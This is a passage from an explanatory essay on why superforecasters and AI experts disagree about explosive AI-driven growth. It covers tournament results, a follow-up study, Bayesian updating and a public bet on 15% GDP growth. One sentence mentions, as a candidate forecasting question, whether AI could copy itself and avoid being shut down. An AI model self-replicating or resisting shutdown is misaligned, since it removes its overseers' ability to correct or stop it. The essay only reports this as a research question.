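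Recent data partly support the concern about adoption. Fortune cites an index based on companies' card payments and invoices, in which the share of American businesses paying for AI rose by only 0.4 percentage points in August 2026, to 56.1%. At that pace it would take about nine years to reach 100%. But the index counts a firm that buys one subscription the same as one that automates a whole department, so it could understate how fast use is growing.

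### The 2022 tournament

In an earlier project, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute spent four months in 2022 testing whether debate could bring the two sides together. The 169 forecasters included 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, according to Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026). The experts came from several fields, including nuclear weapons and biological risks, and only a few specialised in AI. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up some of the results with the institute, describes four stages that rewarded persuasive explanations as well as accuracy.

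One question was whether world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100. Asterisk reports that the median superforecaster gave this a 5% chance before the debate, and the median AI expert 25%. After the debate, the superforecasters' median had fallen to 2.5% and the AI experts' was still 25%, which widened the gap from fivefold to tenfold.

Different expectations about AI can't explain most of that gap. The tournament also asked when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that the median superforecaster gave this a 20.5% chance by 2050 and roughly a three in four chance by 2100. Dividing the superforecasters' 2.5% chance of a year of 15% growth by three quarters gives about a 3% chance that AGI would bring such a year by the end of the century. For the AI experts, that chance must be at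 least 25%, even if they were certain of AGI, unless they expected such growth without it.

The division is rough, because it combines medians from different questions and only 27 to 32 superforecasters answered the question about Bostrom. Part of the gap also comes from timing, since the superforecasters thought AGI more likely to arrive after 2050 than before, which leaves less time for growth to follow. But an eightfold difference is too large for timing alone to explain, so the tournament results support Karger and colleagues more than they support Cunningham.

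Past accuracy doesn't show whether to trust superforecasters or experts more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the two groups had done about equally well on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose answers were known by publication. Those questions concerned short-term matters such as renewable energy and AI benchmarks, and nobody has a track record of forecasting growth in 2100.

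### The follow-up with 22 participants

The tournament's participants had dozens of questions to answer, so they may not have engaged properly with the arguments about AI. The institute tested this in April and May 2023 with 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. Each group learned to summarise the other's arguments well.

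The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation. Participants did not debate economic growth, so the project is only indirect evidence about this dispute. The sceptics' median forecast moved from 0.10% to 0.12% and the worried group's from 25% to 20%. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their forecasts gave a reason unrelated to the debate, which was that politicians and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

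The two groups gave similar forecasts of AI's cognitive abilities. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median worried participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people at cognitive work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. But when the institute asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median sceptic said 2450 and the median worried participant said 2045. Some sceptics argued, as sceptics of explosive growth do, that AI would also need strong physical abilities and that a "long tail" of tasks would still require people.

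Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for questions whose answers, due by 2030, would bring the groups closer together. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down, but the researchers calculated that learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap. AI's near-term economic effects, often discussed as a possible test, did not seem likely to change many minds either.

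### Weak arguments and starting beliefs

The Asterisk article offers an explanation for this stalemate. Its author, a self-described sceptic, recalls taking part in the magazine's 2023 debate on explosive growth. He must be Matt Clancy, because the only other participant, Besiroglu, argued the other side.

Clancy thinks debate changes few minds because the arguments on both sides are weak evidence. Jones and Tonetti's model, for example, produces explosive growth under some assumptions and ordinary growth under others, so someone who already favours one outcome has little reason to switch. In Clancy's view, people base their forecasts on a lifetime of evidence about how the world works, almost none of it about AI.

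Bayes' rule, the formula for updating beliefs, shows what this means:

odds after the argument = odds before × strength of the argument

An argument's strength is how many times more likely we would be to find it if explosive growth were coming than if it were not. An argument of strength 2 moves someone at 5% to 9.5% and someone at 25% to 40%. Both have updated correctly, but they now disagree more. An argument of strength 100 would move them to 84% and 97%, which is close to agreement, but no growth model is nearly that strong.

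Different starting beliefs explain only part of the disagreement. When the superforecasters dropped from 5% to 2.5%, their odds roughly halved. If the AI experts had given the debate the same weight, they would have fallen from 25% to 14%, but their median did not move. The two groups must also have judged the same arguments differently. In their follow-up, Rosenberg and colleagues found that the worried group put more weight on theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments help with forecasting. The case for explosive growth is also a theoretical argument with several steps.

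Clancy concedes that his explanation is partly circular, since a strong argument is by definition one that changes minds. People may also ignore good arguments out of loyalty to their group. Rosenberg and colleagues found that, for each group, one of the most informative signals would be whether their own peers changed their minds. They think trust in peers' reasoning is the more likely explanation, but they can't rule out social pressure.

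Moll suggests in Fortune that the high forecasts come from AI insiders extrapolating from their own industry to the whole economy, a mistake he says industry insiders also made during Germany's gas crisis in 2022. This could explain some of the forecasts from AI companies, but not Davidson's or Binder's, which rest on economic models and on data from hundreds of industries.

### The bet on 15% growth

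Growth statistics may eventually settle the dispute if arguments don't. In August 2026, five people on X agreed to the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*. The philosopher William MacAskill staked $10,000 on fast growth, and Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $25,000 each. Moll staked $40,000 and Andrew Ho $200,000 against it. The fast-growth side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, American real GDP per head is at least 15% above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. Because the comparison is with a previous peak, a rebound from a recession does not count.

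The fast-growth side stands to win $240,000 and lose $60,000. It breaks even when

p × $240,000 = (1 − p) × $60,000

which gives a probability *p* of 20%. People who bet to make money should take the fast-growth side if they think the chance is above 20%, and the other side if they think it is below. The terms therefore reveal very little about what the five actually believe. Moll could privately think the chance is 1% or 15%.

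The fast-growth side may need a probability higher than 20% to break even. If they win, they will be paid in a world where everyone is much richer and an extra dollar matters less, but the stakes are adjusted only for inflation. If a dollar were worth half as much to them in a boom, they would need a probability of 33%. The bettors also put no money aside in advance, so the winners have to trust the losers to pay.

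A win for the fast-growth side would be strong evidence against Moll and Imas's forecast. It would show that the world's largest economy could grow 15% a year for at least one year despite physical bottlenecks, but not that growth could reach 30% or last a decade.

We would learn much less from a loss, because it could have several causes. AI might have improved more slowly than expected, robots might still be scarce, firms might have been slow to adopt them, or output might have grown in ways not counted in GDP. Someone who expects full automation in 2032 could lose the bet and still be right about everything else, since the first doubling takes several years in Binder's model.

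Growth can also be very fast without reaching the threshold. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, GDP grows by 15% in 2030, which is only about 14.4% per head if the population grows by 0.5%. If output per head grew by 12% a year for five years, Americans would be 76% richer. Moll would still win the bet, even though growth had far exceeded his own baseline of 4–5%.
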